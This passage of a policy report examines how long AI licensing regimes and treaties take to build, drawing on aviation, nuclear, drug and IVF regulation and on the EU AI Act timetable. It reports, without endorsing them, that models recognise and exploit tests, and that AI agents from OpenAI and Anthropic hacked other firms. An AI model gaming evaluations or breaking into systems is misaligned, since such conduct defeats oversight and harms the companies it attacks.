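# How long it takes to build licensing and international agreements for advanced AI, and whether there is time

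## What has to be built, and when does the clock start?

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose artificial intelligence (AI) systems of their time. A small number of companies build them, and in most countries a company can train and release one without the government's permission. Since 2023, researchers, legislators and some of the companies have proposed licensing, which would require developers to get that permission. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, proposed licensing to a US Senate committee in May 2023. Others want countries to agree on limits together, because a ban in one country doesn't stop a laboratory in another.

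Licensing or an international agreement would require a statute, a staffed office, a set of tests, and perhaps inspectors who can work across borders. Whether there is time to build these depends on how many years the work takes, the date we count from, and how soon AI gains the capabilities that the rules should be in place for.

### The parts of a licensing regime

A licence is permission to do what the law otherwise forbids. *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* (Guha, Lawrence and colleagues, 2024), which compares four ways to regulate AI in the United States, uses roughly this definition. Any licensing regime therefore starts with a prohibition, since without one nobody has a reason to apply. It also needs standards or tests for judging applications, a procedure for applying, and a regulator with qualified staff and the power to refuse or revoke licences and punish violations.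 American vaccine licensing has all of these. A manufacturer sends the Food and Drug Administration, the federal medicines regulator, its data on the vaccine, its laboratory and human studies, and a draft label. It may not sell the vaccine until the agency has reviewed the application, sometimes with an inspection, and approved it.

Any one part can hold up the rest. A regulator that has the power to refuse a license but no accepted test can hardly justify a refusal. If it has good tests but too few examiners, it falls behind on applications or approves them without proper review.

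A government must first decide which AI activities need a licence. *Licensing Frontier AI Development* (Smith, 2024) separates three stages, each of which could have its own licence: assembling the computing hardware, training the model and deploying it. Microsoft, for example, would hold a licence for a data centre, and OpenAI would apply for one to train a model there and later for another to deploy it. If only deployment needed a licence, a thief could steal a model from a badly secured data centre before anyone had applied to deploy it. Typical conditions would cover security, tests for dangerous capabilities during training, and monitoring after deployment. For the riskiest systems, *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung and Korinek, 2024) proposes that the developer present a "safety case", an argument with evidence that the system poses no unacceptable risk. The regulator would examine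 that case and would not have to prove that the system is dangerous.

The tests are probably the least ready part. Crash tests work because engineers know how cars tend to crash, but a general-purpose model has no single use to test against, as Guha and colleagues point out, and developers update their models so often that a regulator would also have to decide which changes require a new licence. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the evidence by more than 100 experts, found that reliable testing before release had become harder because models now more often recognise tests and exploit loopholes in them.

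The next step is to hire staff. Most people who understand machine learning work in companies and universities. Smith thinks speed may be the most important quality in a regulator of this field.

There is also a case against building a licensing system at all. Guha and colleagues argue that the cost of getting a licence would protect the largest companies from competition. They add that a threshold set by computing power would miss smaller models once these match the larger ones. If they are right, a government could spend years building a licensing system with its threshold in the wrong place.

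### What falls short of a licence

Much of what governments and companies have done about frontier AI resembles licensing, but without the power to refuse permission. In July 2023, seven companies made voluntary safety commitments at the White House. In 2025, 12 companies published or updated plans for managing the risks of more capable models, according to Bengio and colleagues. A few jurisdictions have begun to turn such practices into law, but most remain voluntary, and a company that abandons a voluntary practice usually risks only its reputation.

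A disclosure duty is legally binding, but it only requires a developer to report information. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required companies to report on any model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Anderljung and Korinek soon pointed out that if the Commerce Department learned a company was about to release a dangerous model without adequate safeguards, it was unclear what the government could do about it. A later administration rescinded the order.

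Registration requires a developer to identify itself and its product to an agency before it can legally operate. Hadfield (2026), in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, describes a national registry for frontier models that she and two colleagues first proposed in July 2023. Developers would report, in confidence, a model's size, its training data, the tests run on it and what they know of its capabilities and risks, but they would not have to pass any test or meet any standard. Commercial buyers would face penalties for using an unregistered model, so the agency could quickly halt a model's deployment by suspending its registration. Hadfield calls this an "off-switch".

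So a regime's name is a poor guide to how strict it is. The US Environmental Protection Agency "registers" pesticides, but it weighs the costs and benefits of each one before approving it, so it is effectively licensing them. Under a licensing regime, unlike the weaker forms, an official can refuse permission before the activity begins. This distinction affects how long a regime takes to build, because a government can set up a registry without first deciding what a safe model is. Hadfield sees the registry as a starting point for later regulators, since its staff would be learning the technology while legislators were still arguing about standards. A country that starts with a registry still has to build a licensing regime, though it may have less left to build.

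### What an international agreement adds

A national licence covers only companies that operate in the country or sell into it. A treaty can reach further, but it binds states rather than companies. Negotiators first agree on a text, and governments then sign it. Signing normally signals an intention to join but does not yet bind them to the treaty's terms. Each state then ratifies the treaty by giving its formal consent, often after a vote in its legislature. The treaty enters into force for the states that have ratified it once it has the number of ratifications its text requires.

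Even then, a state has to make its companies comply, usually through domestic law. The time a treaty takes can therefore include the years needed to build a national licensing regime, unless the parties have already built theirs.

An agreement also needs verification, a way for each party to check that the others are keeping it. A licensing authority can demand documents from a company on its own territory and fine it for lying, but no state has that power over another unless the other grants it. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a proposal for a halt led by the United States and China, treats assurance against secret projects as a key aim of the agreement. It also warns that some possible developments in AI would rule out robust monitoring. If that is right, delay is risky because a treaty that inspectors could enforce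 today might be unenforceable by the time it took effect.

An inspecting body has to be built separately, with its own budget, staff and rights of access. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) treats domestic regulation, an international agency and an agreement on AI chips separately, and expects states to reach them incrementally. Its model is nuclear power, where governments have been extending domestic regulation for about seventy years. A regime like that has no completion date, so any measure of how long it took depends on the end date chosen.

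### The stages of a lead time

Lead time here means the time from a named starting event to the day a rule or agreement actually constrains someone. A licensing law goes through six stages in that time. The table shows the years for an invented country that decides to license an invented technology.

| Stage | Event that marks it | Year |
|---|---|---|
| Recognition of the problem | The government's scientific advisers publish a warning | 0 |
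| Proposal | A minister introduces a bill | 6 |
| Enactment | Parliament passes the bill | 8 |
| Rulemaking and standards | The regulator issues detailed binding rules and tests | 11 |
| Staffing | Enough examiners are in post, and the duty to hold a licence begins | 12 |
| First enforced decision | The regulator refuses an applicant | 15 |

People can give different but accurate answers about how long the same licensing regime took to build, because they count between different events. A minister might say two years, from the bill's introduction to its passage. Someone interested only in the civil service might say four, from passage to the day companies needed a licence. A critic might say fifteen, from the first warning to the first refusal of a licence. From here on, this report names the start and end events for every duration.

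There is no obviously correct event at which to start or stop the clock. Counting from the first warning includes years when hardly anyone was trying to legislate, so it overstates how long the work takes once a government wants it done. Counting from the bill leaves out the persuading, which took six years in the invented country and was the longest stage. Companies there had to start obeying the rules in year 12, known in legal language as the application date, and the regulator first turned down an applicant in year 15. The application date is the better endpoint for judging whether rules were in place in time. The first refusal is better evidence of whether they worked, though it can come late simply because the early applicants were good.

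*The Biggest Risk of Embodied AI is Governance Lag* (Liu, 2026), an article about robots and jobs, offers a stricter test for when the clock stops. A government's response counts only when it changes an enforceable obligation, opens a formal regulatory review or delivers funded support. Public statements and preliminary consultations do not count. Liu adds that a regulator may act promptly on everything it sees and still be far behind if companies report only a small share of what they deploy.

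The stages can also overlap. A standards body can draft tests before a law passes, and a regulator can recruit while it writes rules, so a determined government could finish sooner than the invented one without skipping any stage. But some of the order is fixed, since nobody can refuse a licence before a law requires one.

### The pacing problem and Collingridge's dilemma

The worry that these stages take too long is much older than AI. Lawyers have raised it about railways, computers, in vitro fertilisation and the internet. Scholars call it the pacing problem, which *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026) defines as the structural inability of legal institutions to keep up with technological change.

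Bennett Moses (2007), in *Recurring Dilemmas*, objects that the image of a race treats law and technology as two objects at measurable positions on a track, and breaks the supposed lag into four problems. A new technology may need a special law, leave people unsure how an old rule applies, make an old rule cover too much or too little, or remove the reason for the old rule. Only the need for a special law calls for a new regime. Courts can often clear up an uncertain rule when deciding cases. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) makes the same point about AI: "Fraud is still fraud", whatever tool the fraudster uses. It also warns that premature regulation may lock in early designs. One expert consulted on European AI policy for *Governing rapid technological change* (2025) called the lag "an old argument and not universally true".

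These replies are good where the law already punishes the harm. They are weaker for licensing, because only a legislature can create a duty to get permission in advance, and a court that punishes someone after a disaster has acted too late to prevent it.

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, argued that early in a technology's life a government can still change its course but does not know enough about its harms to justify doing so. By the time the harms are plain, companies, workers and customers depend on the technology, and "control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*). Collingridge's dilemma explains why the building begins late and why a late start makes it slower still, whereas the pacing problem concerns how long the building takes once it has begun.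 Bengio and colleagues describe a present-day version of the dilemma for AI, the "evidence dilemma", in which a government that acts too early may entrench measures that do not work, and one that waits for conclusive data may leave society exposed to serious harm.

*Social Control of Technological Risks* tests the dilemma against several decades of environmental and safety regulation and finds it real but far from disabling. Governments let millions of polluting cars onto the road and cleaned them up afterwards. Regulation lagged and then caught up, most readily where people already understood what caused the harm. The article lists AI among the diffuse, loosely defined technologies that governments have found hardest to control. Regulating late also works, according to the article, only if nature does not collapse suddenly or irreversibly while the rules catch up. Much of the disagreement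 over AI is about whether its harms would meet that condition. A long lead time is acceptable to someone who expects gradual, reversible harms, but not to someone who expects a sudden or permanent loss of control.

Collingridge did not think the dilemma hopeless either. Genus and Stirling draw remedies from the book that include keeping several technical options open and preferring decisions that are easy to correct. Hadfield's registry would fit that advice because it commits a government to very little while its officials learn.

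### Lead time against available time

Lead time has to be compared with available time, which is the period from now, or from some other stated event, until AI reaches the capability that the rules were meant to precede. One candidate for that capability is artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across nearly all cognitive work. Forecasters disagree about when AGI will come. The practical consequence, according to *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), is that work may have to start years before the challenge it addresses.

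*The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025), comparing AI with arms control, notes that historians can observe how long past treaties took, while the window for AI is a conjecture about a period that has not yet elapsed. Past regimes also started from nothing, whereas AI governance is already under way in December 2026. The right comparison is therefore between the lead time remaining from the stage each government or negotiation has reached and the time available before AI reaches a stated capability.

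## How long did past national licensing regimes take?

The United States passed licensing laws for aviation, nuclear power and medicines during the twentieth century, and Britain did so for fertility treatment. Official records date most of the steps. In each field, the regulator could issue its first licence within two years of the law passing, and usually within one. Most of the delay came before the law passed. The American regulators also started out much weaker than the agencies people have in mind when they call for an AI equivalent.

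### Aircraft

Orville and Wilbur Wright made the first powered flight on 17 December 1903. For more than 22 years afterwards, the United States had no peacetime law requiring federal licences for pilots or aircraft. The Post Office began regular air mail between Washington, Philadelphia and New York on 15 May 1918 (Federal Aviation Administration, *The Foundation*). A year later, President Wilson proposed that the Commerce Department license pilots and inspect aircraft, but Congress did not act (ATC History, *FAA History*).

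Many in the aviation business wanted federal rules, so industry resistance doesn't explain the delay. Airlines had no liability insurance and faced a nervous public. Herbert Hoover, then Secretary of Commerce, called aviation "the only industry that favors it be regulated by the government". Downs's *Calvin Coolidge, Dwight Morrow, and the Air Commerce Act of 1926* gives three reasons why several earlier bills failed: many politicians distrusted aircraft makers because of the country's dismal production record in the First World War, the aviation lobby could not agree on what to ask for, and defenders of states' rights feared a federal takeover.

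A dispute over the armed forces finally led Congress to pass a bill. In September 1925 the Navy airship Shenandoah broke up in a storm, and General Billy Mitchell, who wanted an independent air force, accused the government of criminal neglect. His allies in Congress wanted to put all aviation, civil and military, under one department. President Coolidge objected to the expense and asked a banker friend, Dwight Morrow, to lead an inquiry. The inquiry first met on 27 September, heard 99 witnesses and published its report just over a month later. The Senate passed a bill on 14 December, the House passed its own version on 12 April, and Coolidge signed the compromise on 20 May 1926, less than nine months after the crash.

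The U.S. *Air Commerce Act of 1926* required aircraft flown in interstate commerce to be registered by the Secretary of Commerce, and their pilots and mechanics to hold certificates. It did not require licenses for flying within a single state. A violation carried a $500 penalty. An applicant who was refused a certificate could demand a public hearing. The Secretary had to hold it within 20 days and decide within ten days of its end, or the refusal was invalid. The Secretary could accept inspection reports from the manufacturer's own employees, and could demand full design details only for aircraft whose first application came more than eight months after the Act passed.

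The office took months to build. William MacCracken, a lawyer who had helped write the bill, became its first head on 11 August 1926. Hoover saved time and money by using staff he already had. The Bureau of Lighthouses took on the airways, the Bureau of Standards did the research, and the Coast and Geodetic Survey made the maps (FAA 2012). MacCracken issued the first regulations on 31 December. The Buhl company applied for a type certificate for its Airster biplane on 31 January 1927 and received it on 29 March, according to *The First Federal Aircraft Type Certificate*. A type certificate approves a design, so that an inspector need not examine every copy from scratch. MacCracken received the first pilot's licence on 6 April.

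The first certificate came ten months after enactment. The FAA's *William P. MacCracken, Jr.* explains that pilots, owners and mechanics who applied by 1 May 1927 could carry on as before until 1 July while they waited for an answer, so the rules did not apply to them in practice until more than 13 months after enactment. The number of approvals also grew slowly. The office had approved nine designs by the end of June 1927 and 287 by the middle of January 1930, according to the same source.

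The arrangement lasted only 12 years. MacCracken's office and its successor investigated accidents that their own work might have helped cause, and Downs traces the later independent investigators to this conflict. On 23 June 1938, the U.S. *Civil Aeronautics Act* created a new Civil Aeronautics Authority. By the 1950s a Civil Aeronautics Board made the safety rules while a separate Civil Aeronautics Administration ran air traffic control, and the armed forces controlled their own flights.

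This system didn't prevent midair collisions. The FAA (2022) counts 65 in the United States between 1950 and 1955, and on 30 June 1956 two airliners collided over the Grand Canyon, killing all 128 people aboard. Their pilots were flying under visual rules, which made them responsible for spotting other aircraft. Funding increased before the law changed, with funds for airway facilities rising from $16 million to $75 million in the fiscal year that began the day after the collision. In December 1957 the Administration designated all airspace above 24,000 feet as a control area, but pilots in clear weather could still fly through it without a controller's clearance, and only the Board could change that rule.

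Reform came 26 months after the Grand Canyon collision. Eisenhower had appointed an adviser on aviation facilities, Edward Curtis, in February 1956, before the collision. Curtis proposed an independent agency in May 1957, and in August Congress set up a temporary board to modernise the airways. In the spring of 1958 there were two fatal collisions between civil and military aircraft. *Air Law*, a law-review article on the resulting Act, credits these collisions with persuading Congress that it had to act at once. Eisenhower asked for legislation on 13 June and signed the Federal Aviation Act on 23 August. According to the FAA, the new agency opened on 31 December 1958 with inherited functions and staff. The airspace was then under unified civil control, 32 years after the first licensing law.

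### Nuclear power

The United States banned private nuclear power before the industry existed. The first reactor ran on 2 December 1942 as part of the secret wartime bomb project. On 1 August 1946, a year after Hiroshima, the first Atomic Energy Act gave the government a virtual monopoly on atomic energy and created the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) to manage it, so private companies could not build power reactors. According to the Department of Energy (DOE), President Eisenhower signed a second Atomic Energy Act eight years later, on 30 August 1954, which let companies own reactors if the AEC licensed them.

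Licensing here relaxed a ban, so the regulator never had to catch up with companies that were already running plants. AI companies are already training and releasing models, so a regulator would have to catch up with them, as MacCracken did.

The main motive for the US Atomic Energy Act of 1954 was fear of falling behind Britain and the Soviet Union, according to *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation* (Walker, 2000). One member of the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) spoke of a "nuclear power race". No accident prompted the law, which came less than nine months after Eisenhower announced his "Atoms for Peace" programme at the United Nations on 8 December 1953. The Act required the AEC to encourage the nuclear industry and to protect the public from it, while the agency went on making nuclear weapons.

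The AEC started work on the rules almost immediately. In October 1954 it put an agency lawyer, Harold Price, in charge of a task force, and its general manager expected the regulations to take at least six months of solid work. The AEC published a draft of the main rule for reactors in April 1955, but the agency's limits on radiation exposure took effect only in February 1957, about two and a half years after enactment. The team that assessed reactor hazards had only an engineer, a physicist and two secretaries when it joined Price's division, though it grew to 19 people within a year. The team could draw on an expert committee that had been reviewing the government's own reactors since 1947, and without those years of practice the AEC would probably have needed much longer.

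A utility needed a permit to build and then a licence to operate. *Private Atom Power Stations in U.S.* (Press, 1956) reports that the AEC approved construction of the first two large private stations, one near New York and one near Chicago, on 4 May 1956, 20 months after enactment and nine months before the exposure limits came into force. *Friday Nuclear Matinee* (ANS Nuclear Cafe, 2013) reports that the Vallecitos plant in California held Power Reactor License No. 1. Vallecitos started its reactor in August 1957, three years after enactment.

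The AEC could move this fast partly because it didn't wait for standards. Engineers did not yet know how steel would age in a reactor or how water would react with uranium, so the agency judged each application separately. It could grant a permit before the applicant had finished the safety analysis if it had "reasonable assurance" that the plant could run without undue risk. The chairman of its safety committee told Congress that deciding whether a hazard was acceptably low was "a matter of competent judgment". Early power reactors also received a class of licence meant for research and demonstration, which the Act said should be regulated as little as possible.

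A dispute in 1956 showed how the agency's promotional duties could affect that judgment. The year before, Commissioner Willard Libby had expressed the prevailing worry that nuclear power might be "killed aborning by unnecessary regulation". In January 1956, a group of utilities applied to build Fermi 1, an advanced reactor called a fast breeder, within 30 miles of both Detroit and Toledo. The safety committee found too little information to be sure that the reactor could run there without endangering the public. The AEC withheld the committee's report from its overseers in Congress and from the governor of Michigan, according to the Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2025). The AEC's chairman attended the groundbreaking while the application was still under review, and the agency later issued a conditional permit.

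In 1954, Congress considered creating separate agencies to promote and regulate nuclear power, but few people understood reactors, and the two agencies would have competed for those experts. Giving both jobs to the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) saved time, but in Walker's judgment it gradually damaged the AEC's credibility on safety. On 11 October 1974, President Ford signed the law that split the AEC, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission began work on 19 January 1975 (NRC, 2025). The United States thus got a regulator with no duty to promote the industry more than 20 years after passing its first reactor licensing law.

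### Medicines

Drug licensing is harder to date because Congress introduced it in pieces. Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, call the resulting system "approval regulation", meaning compulsory testing combined with a regulator's power to refuse approval. Companies run careful trials because the regulator can keep their drugs off the market, and those trials give the regulator the data to make an informed decision. The United States took 56 years to get from its first general drug law to such a system.

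Theodore Roosevelt signed the Pure Food and Drug Act on 30 June 1906. It banned adulterated and mislabelled drugs from interstate trade, but manufacturers needed no permission to sell a new drug, except for makers of vaccines and antitoxins, who had needed a licence since 1902. In 1911 the Supreme Court narrowed the Act by ruling that its ban on false labels covered claims about a drug's ingredients but not promises of a cure. Congress extended the ban to those promises the next year, but prosecutors had to prove that the maker intended to deceive.

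In June 1933 reformers introduced a bill to replace the existing drug law, and it was still in Congress four years later. In the autumn of 1937 a Tennessee company sold a liquid form of sulfanilamide, an early antibacterial drug, dissolved in diethylene glycol, a chemical closely related to antifreeze. The company had not tested it for toxicity, and no law required it to. More than 100 people died, many of them children. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) could seize the stock only because the label called it an "elixir", which implied that it contained alcohol when it did not. President Franklin Roosevelt signed the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act on 25 June 1938, about eight months after the deaths.

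The new-drug rules took effect on the day of enactment. A manufacturer now had to send the FDA evidence that a drug was safe before selling it. An application took effect automatically after 60 days unless the agency objected, so the first applications could clear about two months after enactment. No other regime here could start so soon, partly because the law required so little of the regulator.

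Under the 60-day rule, keeping thalidomide off general sale in the United States depended on one reviewer's persistence. An American company applied to sell the sedative in September 1960. Frances Kelsey, the FDA doctor who reviewed it, found the safety data inadequate and had to object repeatedly to keep the application from taking effect automatically. The German manufacturer withdrew the drug in November 1961, after doctors linked it to severe limb defects in babies. The American company abandoned its application the following March.

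Senator Estes Kefauver had been holding hearings on the drug industry since December 1959, mainly about prices, and had a bill before Congress. Newspapers reported Kelsey's story in July 1962. President Kennedy signed the drug amendments on 10 October, less than three months later and under 11 months after the German withdrawal. The amendments required manufacturers to prove that a drug was effective as well as safe, and barred them from selling it until the FDA had explicitly approved it.

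The new standard also covered drugs that the FDA had allowed onto the market since 1938, and reviewing those took far longer. In 1966 the agency asked the National Academy of Sciences to review several thousand of them, and expert panels did most of the work within three years. The FDA then had to act on the findings, often against manufacturers who contested them. In 1972 a federal court ordered it to keep to a timetable. By 1984, 22 years after the amendments, the agency had dealt with nearly all of the 3,443 products, finding 2,225 effective and 1,051 ineffective. The drafters of an AI licensing law would likewise have to decide what to do about models already in use.

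Congress could not have written the modern trial system into the 1906 Act, because much of the science did not yet exist. Carpenter and Ezell describe the FDA's standards as developing alongside pharmacology and experimental method, and trace part of its sequence of trial phases to work at the National Cancer Institute. Reviewers today also know roughly which harms to look for, such as liver damage, which many drugs can cause and researchers have standard ways to measure. Some of those 56 years therefore went into learning how to test drugs, which a more determined Congress could have funded but not achieved just by passing a law.

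### Fertility treatment in Britain

Louise Brown, the first baby conceived by in vitro fertilisation (IVF), in which doctors fertilise an egg outside the body, was born in Oldham on 25 July 1978. Britain had no law specific to IVF. Four years later, in July 1982, the government asked a committee under the philosopher Mary Warnock to consider what the law should be. In July 1984 the committee recommended a statutory authority to license clinics and embryo research, and a ban on keeping a human embryo in the laboratory beyond 14 days. Philosophers have argued about the 14-day limit ever since, but it is clear enough for researchers to follow and inspectors to check.

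Parliament took more than six years to act on the report. IVF had caused no disaster, and the dispute was over whether scientists should experiment on embryos at all. In February 1985 the House of Commons voted 238 to 66 for a private member's bill to ban such research, which failed only because it ran out of parliamentary time. Scientists and patients' groups spent the next five years making the case for embryo research, and in April 1990 the Commons backed it by 364 votes to 193.

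In 1985, before Parliament legislated, the Medical Research Council and the Royal College of Obstetricians and Gynaecologists set up a Voluntary Licensing Authority, which drew up guidelines, visited clinics and issued licences with no legal force. Inspectors and clinics therefore had about five years of practice when the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act became law on 1 November 1990. The statutory authority took up its licensing powers nine months later, on 1 August 1991, when providing IVF without a licence became a crime. This was the only one of the four regulators that began with nearly its full powers.

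### The intervals compared

For aviation and nuclear power, the table uses the first law that required private operators to have a licence. For medicines, it uses the 1938 Act, the first to require manufacturers to apply before selling a new drug.

| Regime | Technology in use to enactment | Triggering event to enactment | Enactment to first licence |
|---|---|---|---|
| US aviation, 1926 Act | 22 years 5 months from the first flight; 8 years from regular air mail | 8 months from the Shenandoah crash | 10 months to the first type certificate |
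| US nuclear power, 1954 Act | 11 years 9 months from the first reactor; no private power plant existed | Under 9 months from the "Atoms for Peace" speech | 20 months to the first construction permits; about 3 years to the first operating licence |
| US medicines, 1938 Act | No meaningful start; 32 years from the 1906 Act | About 8 months from the sulfanilamide deaths | About 2 months, by default after 60 days |
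| British fertility treatment, 1990 Act | 12 years 3 months from the first birth | About 6 years 3 months from the Warnock report | 9 months to the start of statutory licensing |

The right-hand column is the best evidence here that a government can set up a licensing office quickly, but each of these governments had a head start. Hoover borrowed from the lighthouse service and the map-makers, the AEC had its own reactor experts, the FDA already existed, and the British authority followed a voluntary one. A country with no such body to build on would probably take longer.

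The trigger column measures how long Congress took to finish a licensing law after the trigger. In most of these cases the work was well advanced by then, so the intervals of eight or nine months don't show how quickly a frightened legislature could produce a law from scratch. Several aviation bills had already failed by 1925, and the drug bill was more than four years old when the sulfanilamide patients died.

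We also identify the triggers in hindsight. We call the Grand Canyon collision a trigger because a law followed it, while most of the 65 collisions before it are forgotten. The column leaves out disasters that changed nothing, so it makes legislatures look more responsive than they are.

The choice of cases has the same bias, since all four ended in a working regime. Anyone studying American aviation in early 1925 would have recorded a failure, because after 21 years of flight several bills had been proposed and none had become law. Fertility treatment shows the bias more clearly. The first American IVF baby was born in December 1981, three years after the first British one, and the United States still has no federal body that licenses fertility clinics as the British authority does. Its interval is 45 years so far. An average of four chosen successes, three of them from one country, would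 mean very little.

The left-hand column can exaggerate the delay. Few people flew in 1910, so a licensing office would have had little to do. Counting from the start of regular air mail cuts the aviation figure from 22 years to eight, which seems a fairer measure of how long the government took to license a working industry.

How long these regimes took depends most on what we expect a licence to do. The aviation office of 1927 could accept manufacturers' own inspection reports, the FDA of 1938 treated a drug as approved if the agency didn't object, and the AEC of 1956 permitted construction with safety questions still open. After those first licensing laws, the United States took 32 years to unify control of its airspace, 24 years to require positive approval of new drugs, and 20 years to separate nuclear regulation from nuclear promotion. Nobody pushed hard for these changes for most of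 that time, so a determined government could surely go faster. But if a licence for a frontier model has to be strong enough to stop a dangerous one, ten months from enactment to a first certificate is the wrong precedent to plan around.

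## How long after a law is passed do its rules and standards take effect?

When legislators regulate a new technology, they usually write general duties for companies, such as keeping risks acceptably low, and leave others to decide what is acceptable and how to test for it. In the United States, a federal agency usually does this by writing binding rules. The European Union leaves much of it to private standards bodies. Either method can put years between a law's passage and the date it applies. The first American regulators of aircraft and reactors could start sooner partly because they wrote few detailed rules.

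### American rulemaking

An agency begins by drafting a rule. If the subject is difficult, it may first publish an advance notice to collect views. A White House office then reviews significant drafts, which typically takes 60 days and sometimes 120 or more, according to the Center for Effective Government's *White House Role in Rulemaking Could Improve, Report Says*. Next the agency publishes its proposal, and anyone may comment. It has to respond to the comments when it issues the final rule. In some circumstances it can skip the proposal to save time, as GAO's *Federal Rulemaking* (2012) notes. (GAO is the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress.)

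Opponents can then sue. A court may suspend the rule while it hears the case, and if it strikes the rule down, the agency may have to start again. William Ruckelshaus, a former head of the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), once asserted that opponents challenged 80% of the agency's rules.

GAO's *Federal Rulemaking* (2009) has the best-known timings. It covers 16 important rules, chosen at random from eight offices that regulate such things as aircraft, medicines, air pollution and investment funds. The rules took an average of about four years from the start of work to the final rule, with a range of about one year to nearly 14. GAO warned that the sample did not represent all agencies, and the agencies kept too few records for GAO to determine how long each procedural requirement took.

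Public Citizen, a consumer group, found a lower figure in a study summarised in Legal Planet's *The Slow Pace of Rulemaking* (2016). An "economically significant" rule took about two and a half years from its first appearance in the government's published agenda, and almost four years at the EPA. Rules that began with an advance notice averaged more than four years, although this may be because complicated or contentious rules are more likely to begin with one.

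The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, denies that slowness is a general problem and puts the median at 13 months. That figure includes some rules that agencies finished almost instantly, and times vary widely between agencies. The median rule takes just over a year at the agency that runs Medicare. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration, which expects industry to oppose nearly everything it does, completed only four rules in the period Cato studied, which took an average of ten years from proposal to completion.

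These figures are compatible because the first two studies concentrated on important rules, while Cato's median includes routine ones. A licensing rule for frontier models would be contentious, technically difficult and probably new to the agency writing it, so two and a half to four years seems a better guess than 13 months. The Atomic Energy Commission's radiation limits, which took effect about two and a half years after the 1954 Act, fit that range. The draft SAFE AI Act, an American bill, includes an 18-month delay, which would be quick by these standards. Congress can speed up the process by putting more detail in the statute, but then it has to settle the technical arguments itself.

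### How standards bodies reach agreement

At the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), national standards bodies vote on whether to start a project. Experts, many of them employed by companies that will use the standard, then write a draft. The national bodies comment on it, the experts revise it, and the national bodies eventually hold a formal vote. The draft passes if two-thirds of the committee's participating members support it and no more than a quarter of all votes cast are against it.

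Before that vote, ISO expects the committee to reach consensus by resolving any serious, sustained objection, though it doesn't require unanimity. A determined minority can therefore delay a draft for months. ISO says a standard usually takes about three years from first proposal to publication.

The main European bodies, CEN and its electrical counterpart CENELEC, work in much the same way, though they give larger countries more votes. The EU also has a category called the harmonised standard. The European Commission, the EU's executive, requests one, CEN and CENELEC write it, and the Commission decides whether to list it in the EU's Official Journal. Once the Commission lists it, regulators presume that a company following the standard is complying with the law. A company may ignore the standard, but then it has to show in some other way that it complies.

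### The timetable of the EU AI Act

The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, 19 months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The proposal sorted uses of AI by risk. The Parliament and the Council, which represents the member governments, later added the chapter on general-purpose models, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its researchers last updated in October 2026. The Act entered into force three years and three months after the proposal. The Council of Europe's AI convention took about two years to negotiate, according to Hoxtell's *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation* (2025).

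The law's entry into force changed little by itself, because legislators had set a separate application date for each group of duties. In 2026 they moved some of those dates with an amending law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, usually called the Digital Omnibus on AI.

| Date | What begins | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 August 2024 | The Act enters into force | In force, with amendments from July 2026 |
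| 2 February 2025 | Bans on eight practices, such as social scoring | Apply |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for developers of general-purpose models | Apply |
| 2 August 2026 | The Commission's power to enforce those duties; most other rules | In use: first formal requests for information sent on 24 August |
| 2 December 2026 | A ban on AI systems that make sexual images of people without consent, or of children; marking of AI-generated content by systems already on sale in August | Newly in application |
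| 2 December 2027 | Duties for high-risk uses, such as hiring and credit scoring | Original date was 2 August 2026 |
| 2 August 2028 | Duties for high-risk AI inside regulated products | Original date was 2 August 2027 |

Companies still don't have to meet the high-risk duties at the core of the 2021 proposal, but the duties for general-purpose models, which legislators added late, have applied since August 2025.

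### General-purpose models: a code instead of a standard

The European Commission treats a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 computing operations and it can generate language, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *EU rules on general-purpose AI models start to apply tomorrow*. Developers must disclose information about how they trained it. Those building the most advanced models must also notify the Commission and assess and reduce "systemic risks", meaning large-scale harms, according to the Commission. These developers don't have to wait for permission, so the Act doesn't license frontier models.

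The Act doesn't specify how a developer should assess such risks. Independent experts started drafting a code of practice in the autumn of 2024, with comments from around a thousand participants, and the Commission published it on 10 July 2025. That was ten weeks after the date set in the Act but three weeks before the duties began. The drafting took about ten months, compared with the usual three years for an ISO standard, largely because the appointed experts wrote the code themselves and didn't need national standards bodies to approve it by vote.

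This speed had drawbacks. Signing the code is voluntary, and the European Parliament points out that a developer that follows it gets no presumption of compliance. The Commission says most of the relevant developers have signed. As of October 2026, the Commission had not even requested harmonised standards for general-purpose models.

The legislators also delayed enforcement until a year after these duties began. During that year the AI Office, the Commission department that supervises the models, could talk to developers about their safety practices but could not fine them. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand documents, examine models, order changes and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (WSGR Data Advisor (2026)).

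Days before the AI Office's powers began, an AI agent from OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A group representing small technology firms complained to Tech Policy Press that Europe's response "has been silence". The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information three weeks after getting its powers (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). By October it was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic because their agents had hacked other firms, although lawyers disputed whether the Act covered such cases (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*).

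In late November the Commission was asking both companies for more detail on how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed since. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) describes these requests and an open letter urging EU leaders to enforce the rules fully, with fines and removal from the market if necessary. Five years and seven months after the law was proposed, enforcement against frontier developers had not gone beyond written questions.

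### Why the high-risk duties are late

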